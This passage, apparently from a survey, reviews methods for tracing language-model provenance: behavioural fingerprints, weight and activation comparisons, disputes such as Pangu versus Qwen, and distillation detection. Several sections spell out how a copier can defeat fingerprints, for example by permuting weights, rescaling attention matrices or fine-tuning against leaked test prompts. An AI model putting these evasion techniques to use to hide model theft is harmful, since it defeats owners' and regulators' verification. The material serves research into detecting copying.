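Bruckner asks models for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53. The full test makes ten such requests in four languages and repeats each up to 30 times. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between two models' answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of two different models.

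The test works well for checking which model is answering. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error were equally common, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims about a model's identity and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. It was much worse at identifying a model's family. When Bruckner assigned each of 163 models to the family of its nearest neighbour, only 59.5% of the assignments were right, compared with 18.4% by chance. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models is a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, because NVIDIA's heavy further training had unintentionally hidden its origin.

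A very close match can still be a useful lead. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the same as the distance between two samples from the same model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan et al., 2026) identifies even smaller differences. It is meant to let regulators check that a service still runs the exact configuration they approved. The method prompts a model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and calculates 57 statistics from the result. The researchers tested it on 237 configurations of 25 models, which differed in temperature, quantization or system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). From 32 answers, it identified the right configuration 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing.

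FLIPS also rarely confused one base model with another, but that isn't evidence that it can tell whether one model was fine-tuned from another. It had been trained on 300 answers from each of the 237 configurations. Only 37 of these had altered weights, 32 because they were quantized and five because they had been edited to stop refusing requests. None was a model that a copier had fine-tuned for a new task, and FLIPS would not have been trained on such a model's answers. When the researchers withheld a tenth of the configurations during training, FLIPS flagged only 41% of them as new, and only 23% of the answers it flagged as new came from withheld configurations.

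The models edited to stop refusing requests show why the two tasks need different tests. LLMmap, an earlier fingerprinting tool, usually identified them as the originals. This is correct for an owner looking for copies, but a regulator who had approved the safe version would need to know about the change.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning is a weak test

Most studies of fingerprints check whether they survive ordinary changes to the model. *KinGuard* (2026), for instance, fine-tuned fingerprinted models on three public instruction datasets. One earlier fingerprint, Chain&Hash, disappeared completely, while KinGuard's own held up better than the others. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived quantization and fine-tuning on general and medical data.

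These experiments are useful for ruling out fragile methods, and they are a fair guide to copiers who don't know or care about the fingerprint. But ordinary fine-tuning changes a fingerprint only by accident, because the training has some other goal, such as better answers to medical questions. A copier who wants to hide can also train the model to change its answers to the owner's secret prompts.

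Software detectors had the same problem with Mossad, which kept changing a program until its similarity score was low enough.

### Ten fingerprints against a determined copier

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests fingerprints against a copier trying to evade them. In the paper's setup, the copier has the model's weights and offers the model to the public as an online service. The copier knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the owner's secret choices, such as which prompts the owner will send. The copier also has no other model of equal quality, since otherwise they would have little reason to steal this one.

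The researchers designed attacks for ten published methods. Eight plant a mark in the model, and the other two look for prompts that the unmodified model already answers in an unusual way. They measured how many of the owner's checks failed and how well the model still did on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science and factual knowledge.

The best attack made every check fail for eight methods, and 94% and 65% of checks fail for the other two. The models generally kept at least 90% of their benchmark performance, so a copier could still have sold a useful service. The method with the 65% result spreads a statistical pattern over many words, and the owner could partly offset the attack by asking more questions.

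Nasery and colleagues trace these failures to four general weaknesses:

- Some owners look for an exact reply that the model has memorised.
- Some models are conspicuously confident when they give the marked reply.
- Some test prompts look nothing like what people normally write.
- Some statistical marks also show up in the model's ordinary answers, where a copier can study them.

They therefore recommend that test prompts look like normal use and that the expected replies not stand out in the model's probabilities. Verification shouldn't depend on exact memorised text. The fingerprints should be independent of each other, and a copier shouldn't be able to discover them by questioning the model.

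The provenance test was not among the ten methods, and it avoids several of these weaknesses. Its prompts are ordinary sentence fragments, the tester can write new ones for every check, and no single reply decides the result. These features make the design more promising, but they don't show that the test would withstand an attack. Nikolić and colleagues mainly tested it against copiers who knew nothing about the method. They acknowledge that deliberately altering a model's outputs could make the test less effective, and they leave defences to later work.

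### How much the copier knows

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested their method, LLMPrint, against copiers who were trying to hide. It works much like IPGuard, which used images near a classifier's decision boundary. Each prompt starts with an instruction to output a random word, followed by a short string of tokens that the researchers adjust until the source model is slightly more likely to output one of two words, such as "cat" rather than "dog". They also keep both words much more likely than any other, so that ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to change which of the two ranks higher. With IPGuard's original objective, which lacks this second condition, they detected no derived models.

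The owner makes 300 such prompts and counts how many of the source's preferences the suspect shares. LLMPrint sets the threshold by measuring the same agreement for 13 unrelated models and adding 1.64 standard deviations to their average. If the suspect's operator reveals only text, the owner sends each prompt 100 times and sees which word appears more often.

The researchers tested LLMPrint on five source models and their derivatives, of which 463 were fine-tuned and 230 were quantized. Using text alone, it detected between 81% and 98% of the derivatives, depending on the source and the kind of change. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the other models as derivatives. It also detected 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama 3 with other models.

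The low rate of false accusations is encouraging, but the innocent suspects all descended from the other four source models, and none was trained separately on the source's own data. The rate for Llama 3 also rose to 9.3% when the owner sent each prompt 200 times instead of 100.

Hu and colleagues suggest that LLMPrint missed some copies mainly because heavy changes had damaged them. This fits Mistral best, because its missed derivatives had lost an average of about 22 percentage points on whichever of three benchmarks showed the largest drop. For the other four source models, the average loss was between 6 and 9 points, so some of those copies might still be worth using.

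For the deliberate attacks, the researchers started with derivatives of Llama 3 that LLMPrint had detected, then modified them to avoid detection. They varied how much the copier knew.

| What the copier knew | Copies still detected |
|---|---|
| The owner's prompts and word pairs | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general idea | 96.7% |

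Only the last row shows the strong robustness that the researchers claim. A copier can read the paper, which prints the opening instruction and the 400 words from which it draws the pairs. An owner can choose a different instruction and different words, so the middle row may be too pessimistic, but the experiments don't show how much that would help. The results also leave out how much ability the modified copies lost, so we can't tell whether evading LLMPrint would be worthwhile.

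### Keeping the test prompts secret

More recent work assumes that copiers will know the method, and tries to rely only on keeping the prompts secret. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tests a case where a copier obtains half of the owner's fingerprints. With enough training, the copier could erase all of the leaked fingerprints, but the others mostly survived. The copy still gave the expected answer to at least 70% of the unleaked fingerprints in one of the two most resistant versions, and at least 80% in the other.

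*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports a similar result for a method that compares the models' internal computations instead of their answers. The copier knew the whole procedure and fine-tuned the model to look different on test inputs the copier had chosen, but the model's similarity to the source fell only slightly on the owner's 200 private inputs. This suggests that internal evidence may be harder to disguise than answers, but the owner needs access to the suspect model's internals to collect it.

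In both cases, the designers of the method also designed the attacks used to test it. Most of the ten methods that Nasery and colleagues defeated had also passed their designers' own tests, although those tests were usually easier. Attacks by other researchers would be better evidence.

The prompts are also hard to keep secret when the owner tests an online service, because every check sends them to the suspect's operator. An operator who recognises them can train the model to answer differently next time. Replacing a set of 300 LLMPrint prompts takes about 60 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The provenance test's sentence fragments take almost no computing to produce, so an owner can use new ones for each check. New fragments would protect against a copier who had trained the model on the old ones, but not necessarily against one who had changed its choice of words more generally.

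## Comparing weights in disputes over open models

Many developers publish their models' weights so that others can run and adapt them. If the suspect model's weights are public, the source model's owner can download them and compare them with the source's, or run both models and compare their activations, without sending test prompts to anyone. The comparison takes some care, because a copier can change almost every number in the file without changing the model's answers.

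### Why comparing the numbers directly fails

The simplest method writes out each model's weights as one long list and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. For lists u and v, this is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|), where |u| = √(u₁² + u₂² + …).

The result is 1 if the lists are the same and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Ten models derived from it scored at least 0.995, while four models with the same architecture but trained separately scored at most 0.015.

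Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so the similarity stays high. Zeng and colleagues tried to lower it by fine-tuning a model both to follow instructions and to move away from LLaMA's weights. By the time the similarity had fallen to 0.87, the model's average benchmark score had dropped from 62.5 to 33.4, little better than guessing.

But a copier can lower the similarity without any training, for example by shuffling the hidden units, as Zhu and colleagues describe. Shuffling the list (4, 0, 3) into (0, 3, 4) lowers its cosine similarity with the original to 12/25, or 0.48, and in a list of billions of positive and negative numbers the similarity falls almost to 0. The copier can also reorder the activations that pass from layer to layer, as long as they change every weight matrix to match.

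Another disguise alters the matrices used in attention, the part of the model that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention multiplies one token's activations by a query matrix W_Q and another's by a key matrix W_K, then multiplies the two results together. If the matrices were single numbers, such as 6 and 2, only their product, 12, would affect the answer, so a copier could replace them with 3 and 4. With full matrices, the copier chooses any invertible matrix C and replaces W_Q with W_Q C and W_K with W_K(C⁻¹)ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The same trick works on the other two attention matrices, W_V and W_O.

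In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the weights of three models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. The cosine similarity between each model and its shuffled copy was 0.0000.

### How HuRef cancels the disguises

HuRef compares products of matrices in which the copier's changes cancel out:

M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ

M_f = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

W₁ and W₂ are the weights going into and out of the hidden units. X contains the embeddings of 4,096 tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent those tokens when they enter the model. After the rescaling disguise, the middle of M_a is

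(W_Q C)(W_K(C⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

just as 3 × 4 and 6 × 2 are both 12. Shuffling the hidden units cancels in W₁W₂ in the same way, and multiplying by X on both sides cancels any reordering of the activations.

Each product is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers whatever the model's size, so HuRef can compare models of different sizes. It calculates the cosine similarity of the tables from the last two layers. The tokens in X are the rarest ones that appear in a large standard collection of text, because later training changes their embeddings least.

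Models descended from LLaMA-7B scored between 0.83 and 1.00 against it. Zeng and colleagues also compared 24 models that they classed as independently trained, and nearly all pairs scored close to 0. The main exception was OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of one model family, which scored 0.46.

Zeng and colleagues then trained four models on the same data in the same batches, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. The similarities between the models' weights were 0.02 to 0.03. Shared training data can make independent models answer alike, but here it had almost no effect on how similar their weights were. However, the experiment used only four small models, with 350 million weights each.

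Zhang and colleagues reported that shuffling lowered Llama-2-7B's HuRef score to 0.19, while the other two models' scores stayed above 0.98. Mathematically, shuffling cannot cause such a drop, so that test may have contained a mistake. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* later found that HuRef's score was stable under four kinds of reordering.

### How SELF avoids choosing tokens

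A dishonest accuser could manipulate HuRef's comparison by choosing which tokens it uses. *SELF* describes a search for tokens that would make Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look alike. After 100 rounds, the similarity of the features HuRef extracts from its tables had risen from 28% to 95%. A judge could prevent this by insisting on HuRef's rule for choosing the tokens, but SELF avoids the problem by using only weights.

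SELF calculates two products for each of the first eight layers, W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_Qᵀ W_K. If the copier reorders the activations with a matrix P and also rescales with C, these become

P(W_Q W_Kᵀ)Pᵀ and Cᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)(C⁻¹)ᵀ.

The first product keeps its singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches space in its main directions. Suppose a matrix triples the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged. If the copier swaps the coordinates, the new matrix triples the second coordinate instead, but the singular values are still 3 and 1. The second product keeps its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches a list of numbers without changing the list's direction.

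SELF takes the 256 largest values of each kind from each layer, scales each set to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between the two models. A total below 24 counts as evidence that one model was derived from the other. Reordering the model OPT-1.3B throughout gave a total of 0.005, and rescaling the attention matrices in all eight layers gave 0.026. These differences are presumably rounding errors.

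Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B specifically to change its fingerprint left it less than 17 away from the original, even after the model had become much worse at predicting text. Attempts to imitate the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B also failed, leaving the model about 53 away from Qwen and only 6 away from Llama.

### How REEF compares activations

REEF runs both models on the same texts and compares how each model's activations relate the texts to one another. It doesn't match individual units, because a copier could have shuffled them.

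Suppose two hidden units give the activations (2, 1) for one text and (0, 3) for another. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3. If a copier swaps the units, the lists become (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the result is still 3. REEF calculates this number for every pair of texts. If A and B hold the two models' activations, with one row per text, the tables of results are K_A = AAᵀ and K_B = BBᵀ. REEF compares them by centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

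CKA(A, B) = h(A, B) / √(h(A, A) × h(B, B)), where h(A, B) = tr(K_A H K_B H).

H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. CKA is in effect the cosine similarity of the two tables after centring. It works even if the models have different numbers of units, because the size of the tables depends only on the number of texts.

Zhang and colleagues used 200 texts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions and answers that tests for common misconceptions. With activations from layer 18, models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.997 on average, and unrelated models scored 0.22. Shuffled copies scored exactly 1.

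### Which method makes fewer mistakes?

The table compares several models with Llama-2-7B, using results from Zeng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *SELF*. High HuRef and REEF scores indicate similarity, as does a low SELF distance.

| Suspect | HuRef | REEF | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Chinese-Llama-2, 13 billion tokens | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
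| CodeLlama, 500 billion tokens | 0.26 | 0.99 | 12.7 |
| Llemma, 700 billion tokens | 0.23 | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, heavily pruned | 0.35 | 0.97 | 16.8 |
| GPT2-Large, unrelated | 0.00 | 0.23–0.60 | 49.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B, unrelated | 0.00 | 0.23–0.68 | 102.6 |

HuRef's scores fall after very long fine-tuning but stay well above those of the unrelated models in the table. They are also below the two OPT models' score of 0.46, so no single threshold would classify every case correctly.

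REEF recognises all of these copies, but its scores for unrelated models depend heavily on the texts used for the comparison. The scores are lowest with TruthfulQA and highest with SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, so an accuser could choose the texts that make a rival's model look most similar. *FNF* (2026) also reports high CKA scores for clearly unrelated models. In the same tests, CKA did not detect the link between SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-7B, although SOLAR's makers had built it from Mistral's weights by increasing the number of layers from 32 to 48.

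*SELF* compares the three methods on 65 models from seven families. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, SELF recognised 98% of related ones, HuRef 89% and REEF 63%. SELF's overall accuracy of 99.6% is less informative, because the researchers chose its threshold of 24 partly based on its results on this benchmark.

Newer methods have had perfect scores in tests. *AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made no mistakes on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also had a perfect score, on 29 pairs, but so did an adapted version of HuRef, which suggests that those pairs were easy. Even with no errors in 90 unrelated pairs, the true rate of false accusation could be as high as 3%. That rate may be low enough for checking one suspect that other evidence points to, but not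 for searching millions of models.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In the 2024 dispute over Llama3-V, the models' answers gave unusually specific evidence. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 both answer questions about images. MiniCPM's developers, who included researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found that both models could read ancient Chinese characters on the university's collection of bamboo strips, and that both made the same mistakes. The developers had labelled the images themselves and not published them, so another team could hardly have trained on them.

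This largely rules out shared public data as an explanation. It doesn't quite prove that anyone copied the weights, because a model trained on MiniCPM's answers about such images could have learned the same skill and mistakes. The weight file provided more direct evidence, because it ran with MiniCPM's own code after someone renamed its parts. That shows an identical structure, which is very unlikely in a model designed separately, though comparing the weight values themselves would provide stronger evidence. Llama3-V's team acknowledged the derivation, as Xu and colleagues recount, so nobody had to decide the case on technical evidence alone.

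### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in June 2025. Its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Qwen-2.5 14B has no separate experts, but a developer can turn such a model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of it, which is called upcycling.

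The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, rather than the individual weights. It calculates the standard deviation of all the numbers in each layer's W_Q, and these values form a curve from the first layer to the last. It does the same for W_K, W_V and W_O, rescales the curves to a common average and spread, and calculates the correlation between the two models' curves.

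| Matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B |
|---|---|
| W_Q | 0.867 |
| W_K | 0.928 |
| W_V | 0.939 |
| W_O | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also checked some known derivatives, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled, and found that their curves closely followed their parents'.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes its statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. A developer can reuse code and still train a model's weights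 from scratch. The Decoder reported that the analysis had since disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it.

The correlation is high enough to justify a closer look, but it is weak proof of copying. Each curve reduces millions of weights per layer to one number, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by coincidence. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between most other pairs suggest that many models share part of the pattern. Different models within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below Pangu's average. Yoon and colleagues give no rate of false accusation, and twelve models are too few to estimate a low rate. They also compared the models' other layers, but used only one pair to show normal variation there.

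The claim that linear changes to the matrices don't affect the method is true only in special cases. If a copier doubles W_Q and halves W_K in every second layer, the model's answers stay the same but the curves change, so a copier could easily evade the test. This doesn't help Huawei's defence, since its curves did match, but it shows how little the method relies on the details of the weights. Both models' weights were public, so comparing invariant products, as SELF does, would have been more convincing, whichever side it supported.

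### Solar Open and GLM

The accusation against Solar Open 100B was based on an even smaller part of the model. The Korean company Upstage had entered it in a government project that required participants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights.

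LayerNorm keeps activations within a suitable range and then multiplies each one by its own weight. These weights normally start at 1 and usually stay positive, so any two lists of weights point in roughly the same direction. For example, (1.1, 0.9, 1.2) and (0.8, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But if we subtract each list's average first, the similarity is −0.5, because the two lists tend to be high in different places.

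For two long, unrelated lists with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s, the cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + s²). With s = 0.18, this is 96.8%. Ko's figure can therefore arise without copying, and it means little unless compared with the same figure for other pairs of models. LayerNorm weights are also poorly suited to detecting real copying. *SELF* reports that they make up about 0.1% of Llama-2-7B's weights, and Yoon and colleagues left them out of their own test because such weights are easy to manipulate.

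Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Such a record can be better evidence of innocence than a low similarity score. Zeng and colleagues compared versions of a small model saved every 50,000 steps and found that the similarity between neighbouring versions rose from 0.56 early in training to 0.94 near the end. A developer who started from someone else's finished weights would have no genuine early versions, and faking a consistent series would take a lot of work.

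Upstage also had to explain similarities in design and code. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a configuration close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 128 experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. Anyone can adopt a published design and train new weights for it. Upstage's chief executive told Digital Today that the company had reused open-source code for running the model, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution.

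Asia Business Daily reported that the dispute was settled after two days. That outcome is consistent with the weak original evidence, but comparing the main weight matrices would have tested the accusation more directly than the LayerNorm score or the similar design did.

### When stored weights are better evidence than answers

Software detectors moved from comparing text to comparing how programs run, but for derived models, the stored weights can be better evidence than behaviour. A coding agent can rewrite a program freely, for example by replacing a loop with a formula, but nobody knows how to rewrite a model's weights as freely without retraining it. The known changes that preserve every answer are simple rearrangements, and multiplying the right matrices together cancels them. Zeng and colleagues state that their list covers every such change that keeps the model's structure, but they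 do not prove it, so others may exist.

Answers are also easier to change than weights. Fine-tuning a chatbot to be more formal may change most of its sentences while moving its weights only slightly. By contrast, two models trained independently on the same data may answer alike, but they start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights.

This advantage disappears if a student doesn't start from its teacher's weights. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B's weights and learned from the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and MPT-7B. Its SELF distance was 0.4 from Llama, but 56 from OpenLLaMA and 45 from MPT, about the same as between unrelated models. *SELF* therefore warns that a negative result doesn't rule out copying through outputs.

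REEF gave FuseLLM similarity scores of 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, which Zhang and colleagues count as successes. But FuseLLM's activations were almost identical to Llama's, with a score of 0.9996, and *SELF* measured only 0.21 between Llama and MPT on the same kind of text. If the 0.62, 0.9996 and 0.21 all came from the same set-up, FuseLLM's score with MPT would also have to be close to 0.21. The 0.62 is therefore doubtful evidence that REEF can detect a teacher model.

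A positive result can mislead too. SELF placed three of DeepSeek's distilled models within 5 of the Qwen and Llama models they started from. The result correctly identifies where their weights came from, but it gives no information about the DeepSeek model that generated their training data.

An outside investigator can't use any of these methods if the suspect's weights are secret. The source model can still be closed, because its owner can use its weights for the comparison. Zeng and colleagues propose that developers publish HuRef's tables instead of the weights, along with a picture of a dog generated from the tables. Models with the same origin would produce similar pictures, which anyone could compare. However, a developer could publish false tables to hide copying, and Zeng and colleagues concede that preventing this might require regulation.

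## Detecting distillation from a student's behaviour

A distilled student keeps its own weights, so comparing weights reveals little about which model it learned from. Huang and colleagues tested HuRef and REEF on 64 distilled students and got AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. An investigator has to look for the teacher's influence in what the student writes or computes.

A teacher's influence on a student is harder to find than the resemblance between a model and its fine-tuned copy. The copy starts with all of the source's answers and changes some of them, whereas the student has its own answers at first and is trained on only a sample of the teacher's, perhaps a few thousand. Its maker may mix these with other data and then train the model further.

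Researchers test what can be detected using students they have trained themselves or public ones whose makers have named the teacher. In the experiments below, nobody had planted a mark in the teacher's answers.

### Sentence patterns in a student's text

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model, on the answers of five larger models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. The students learned to summarise articles, answer questions or follow general instructions. The researchers then tried to identify, from each student's text alone, which model had taught it.

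Two obvious methods failed. The first measured how similar a student's answers were to each candidate teacher's, and its AUC was about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In one test, a student of Llama3-8B had a similarity of 0.54 to its teacher but 0.56 to both Llama3-70B and Mixtral. The second used perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. A teacher should have low perplexity on its student's text, but Gemma's was much higher on its own student's summaries of film reviews.

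Grammatical patterns worked better. If we replace each word with its part of speech, "the recent report suggests" and "a careful study shows" both become determiner, adjective, noun, verb. Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common four-word patterns of this kind and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by the patterns in its answers. The classifier then identified the right teacher from the students' answers roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Counting short runs of actual words did nearly as well on most tasks, and slightly better on general instructions.

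These results show that students pick up some of their teachers' habits, but the evidence is far too weak to support an accusation. The classifier must choose one of the five teachers, so it would pick one even for a model trained without any of them. The researchers did not test attempts to disguise copying, and they warn that teachers trained on the same data may share habits.

### DistillTrace

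Huang and colleagues' method, DistillTrace, also uses the teacher's probabilities, but corrects for how predictable the answers are. A teacher gives a predictable answer a high probability regardless of its source, so DistillTrace checks whether the teacher gives the suspect's answers a higher probability than it gives to unrelated reference models' answers to the same prompts.

The owner sends a prompt to the suspect and calculates the probability p that the teacher assigns to each token of the reply. DistillTrace converts p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.2 for p = 0.9. If L(y) is the average log-odds over a reply y, the result for prompt i is

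Δᵢ = L(suspect's reply) − (average of L over the reference models' replies).

Suppose the suspect's reply has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their log-odds are 2.2, 0 and 1.4, so the average is 1.2. If the reference models' replies average 0.7, Δᵢ is 0.5.

The null hypothesis is that the differences are not typically above zero. DistillTrace tests it with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Four prompts with differences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 have ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the sum is 9 out of a possible 10. If each difference were independently as likely to be positive as negative, a sum of 9 or more would occur in 2 of the 16 combinations of signs, so the p-value is 0.125. Four prompts are too few, and DistillTrace normally uses 200, with four reference models.

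The 64 students in the test answer questions about images. Huang and colleagues produced them by training four small models on the answers of four larger ones (GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Pixtral-12B), using four sets of prompts on geometry, image descriptions, tables and web pages. DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85, but with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of independent models, it detected 33% of the students.

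It detected even fewer when the suspect's operator changed how the model ran. At the same threshold, the share fell to 12% with a system prompt, 19% when the model received retrieved documents with each question, and 10% with different sampling settings. Operators routinely make such changes for ordinary reasons, and none requires training. The experiments did not include a copier trying to evade the test.

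DistillTrace's practical advantage is that it needs only text from the suspect, because the owner can calculate the probabilities with their own model. But the result depends on the reference models, much as Nikolić and colleagues' provenance test depends on its controls. One of the students was Gemma-3-4B, and one of the teachers was Gemma-3-12B. These two Google models probably wrote alike before any distillation, and reference models from other developers would not correct for that similarity.

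### Comparing a student with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, turn the comparison round. They measure how much more probable a teacher's answers became for the student between an earlier version and the current one. Let ℓ be a model's average loss per token on an answer, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. A candidate teacher's score is

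(ℓ of the earlier version) − (ℓ of the current version), averaged over the candidate's answers.

Suppose the loss fell from 1.2 to 0.9 on candidate A's answers and from 0.8 to 0.7 on candidate B's. B's answers are still more probable, but the method selects A because its score is higher, 0.3 against 0.1.

The researchers trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the earlier version, the same probabilities identified only two. The method also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

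The method needed R1's reasoning, and identified none of the seven from the final answers alone. Many commercial services hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, although the owner of such a model would have the full text. The method also needs a suitable earlier version and the student's own probabilities, which a rival may not reveal.

Unusual instructions to the teacher can also weaken the evidence. When the teacher answered in a special format that the investigator didn't know about, the method identified the teacher for only two of four students. That rose to three when the investigator first showed each candidate teacher some of the student's answers.

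Naming the right teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the list contains it. Rawat and colleagues tested the harder task by removing the true teacher from the candidates, so the correct answer was "none of these". Their method names the top candidate only if it leads the next by more than a threshold. It made no false accusations when the threshold was based on other students of the same teachers, but wrongly named a teacher in 5 of 19 cases when the threshold was based only on students of different teachers. An investigator who doesn't know the real teacher is closer to the second situation.

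### Making test images from the student's weights

An investigator who has the student's weights can also use them to create test inputs. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models. The method needs no training data and only query access to the candidate teachers.

For image classifiers, a second network, called a generator, turns random numbers and a label into an image. The generator is adjusted until the student confidently gives each image the intended label. Many classifiers also store the averages and variances of their activations from training, and the images are adjusted until they produce similar values. The images should then resemble the student's training data, on which the student was most likely to have learned to imitate the teacher.

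The investigator sends the images to the student and to each candidate teacher and compares their probabilities. The score for a candidate is

S = average of 1 / (K(student, teacher) + ε),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the student gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". Teacher A gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and teacher B gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. All three models would label the image "cat", but K is 0.027 for A and 0.17 for B. The scores are about 37 and 6, so the method picks A.

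| Students | Candidate teachers | Correct with 100 inputs | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 4 | 87% | 25% |
| ImageNet classifiers | 3 | 75% | 33% |
| Ten public image generators | 3 | 100% | 33% |

For the image generators, which turn a text prompt into a picture, the researchers gave the student and the teacher an empty prompt and the same random starting noise, then compared the pictures. An investigator may not be able to choose the noise when using an online service.

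Shi and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version of the test, pairing each image generator with its true teacher and two others. With 50 inputs, the test was right for 86% of the 30 pairs, compared with 67% for always answering "no".

Mixing in other data makes detection harder here too. The student classifiers learned from the usual weighted mix of correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. When the teacher's probabilities had less than half the weight, a student could be no closer to its teacher than an independent model with the same architecture was. The researchers tested three distillation methods but no deliberate attempts to disguise the copying. They did not test language models, and a student distilled from text never sees the teacher's probabilities.

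### Expert routing

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, look for inherited habits inside mixture-of-experts language models such as Pangu Pro MoE, in which a small network called the router chooses the experts for each token. They record two patterns in the last layer that has experts. Specialisation is how often the router picks each expert for each subject, such as mathematics or chemistry. Collaboration is how often it picks each pair of experts together.

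To compare two models, they calculate how much of one model's pattern they would have to shift between experts to turn it into the other's. Experts have no natural order, so they use whichever matching of the two models' experts gives the smallest distance. If d_spec and d_collab are the distances for the two patterns, the score is

−½ (d_spec + d_collab), with a higher score meaning stronger evidence of distillation.

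Li and colleagues also have a black-box version of this method, called Shadow-MoE, which doesn't need access to either model's internals. They collect a model's answers to 280 prompts and train a copy of an open mixture-of-experts model, Moonlight-16B-A3B, to imitate them. They then record the routing in this copy, so the model that gave the answers doesn't need to have experts.

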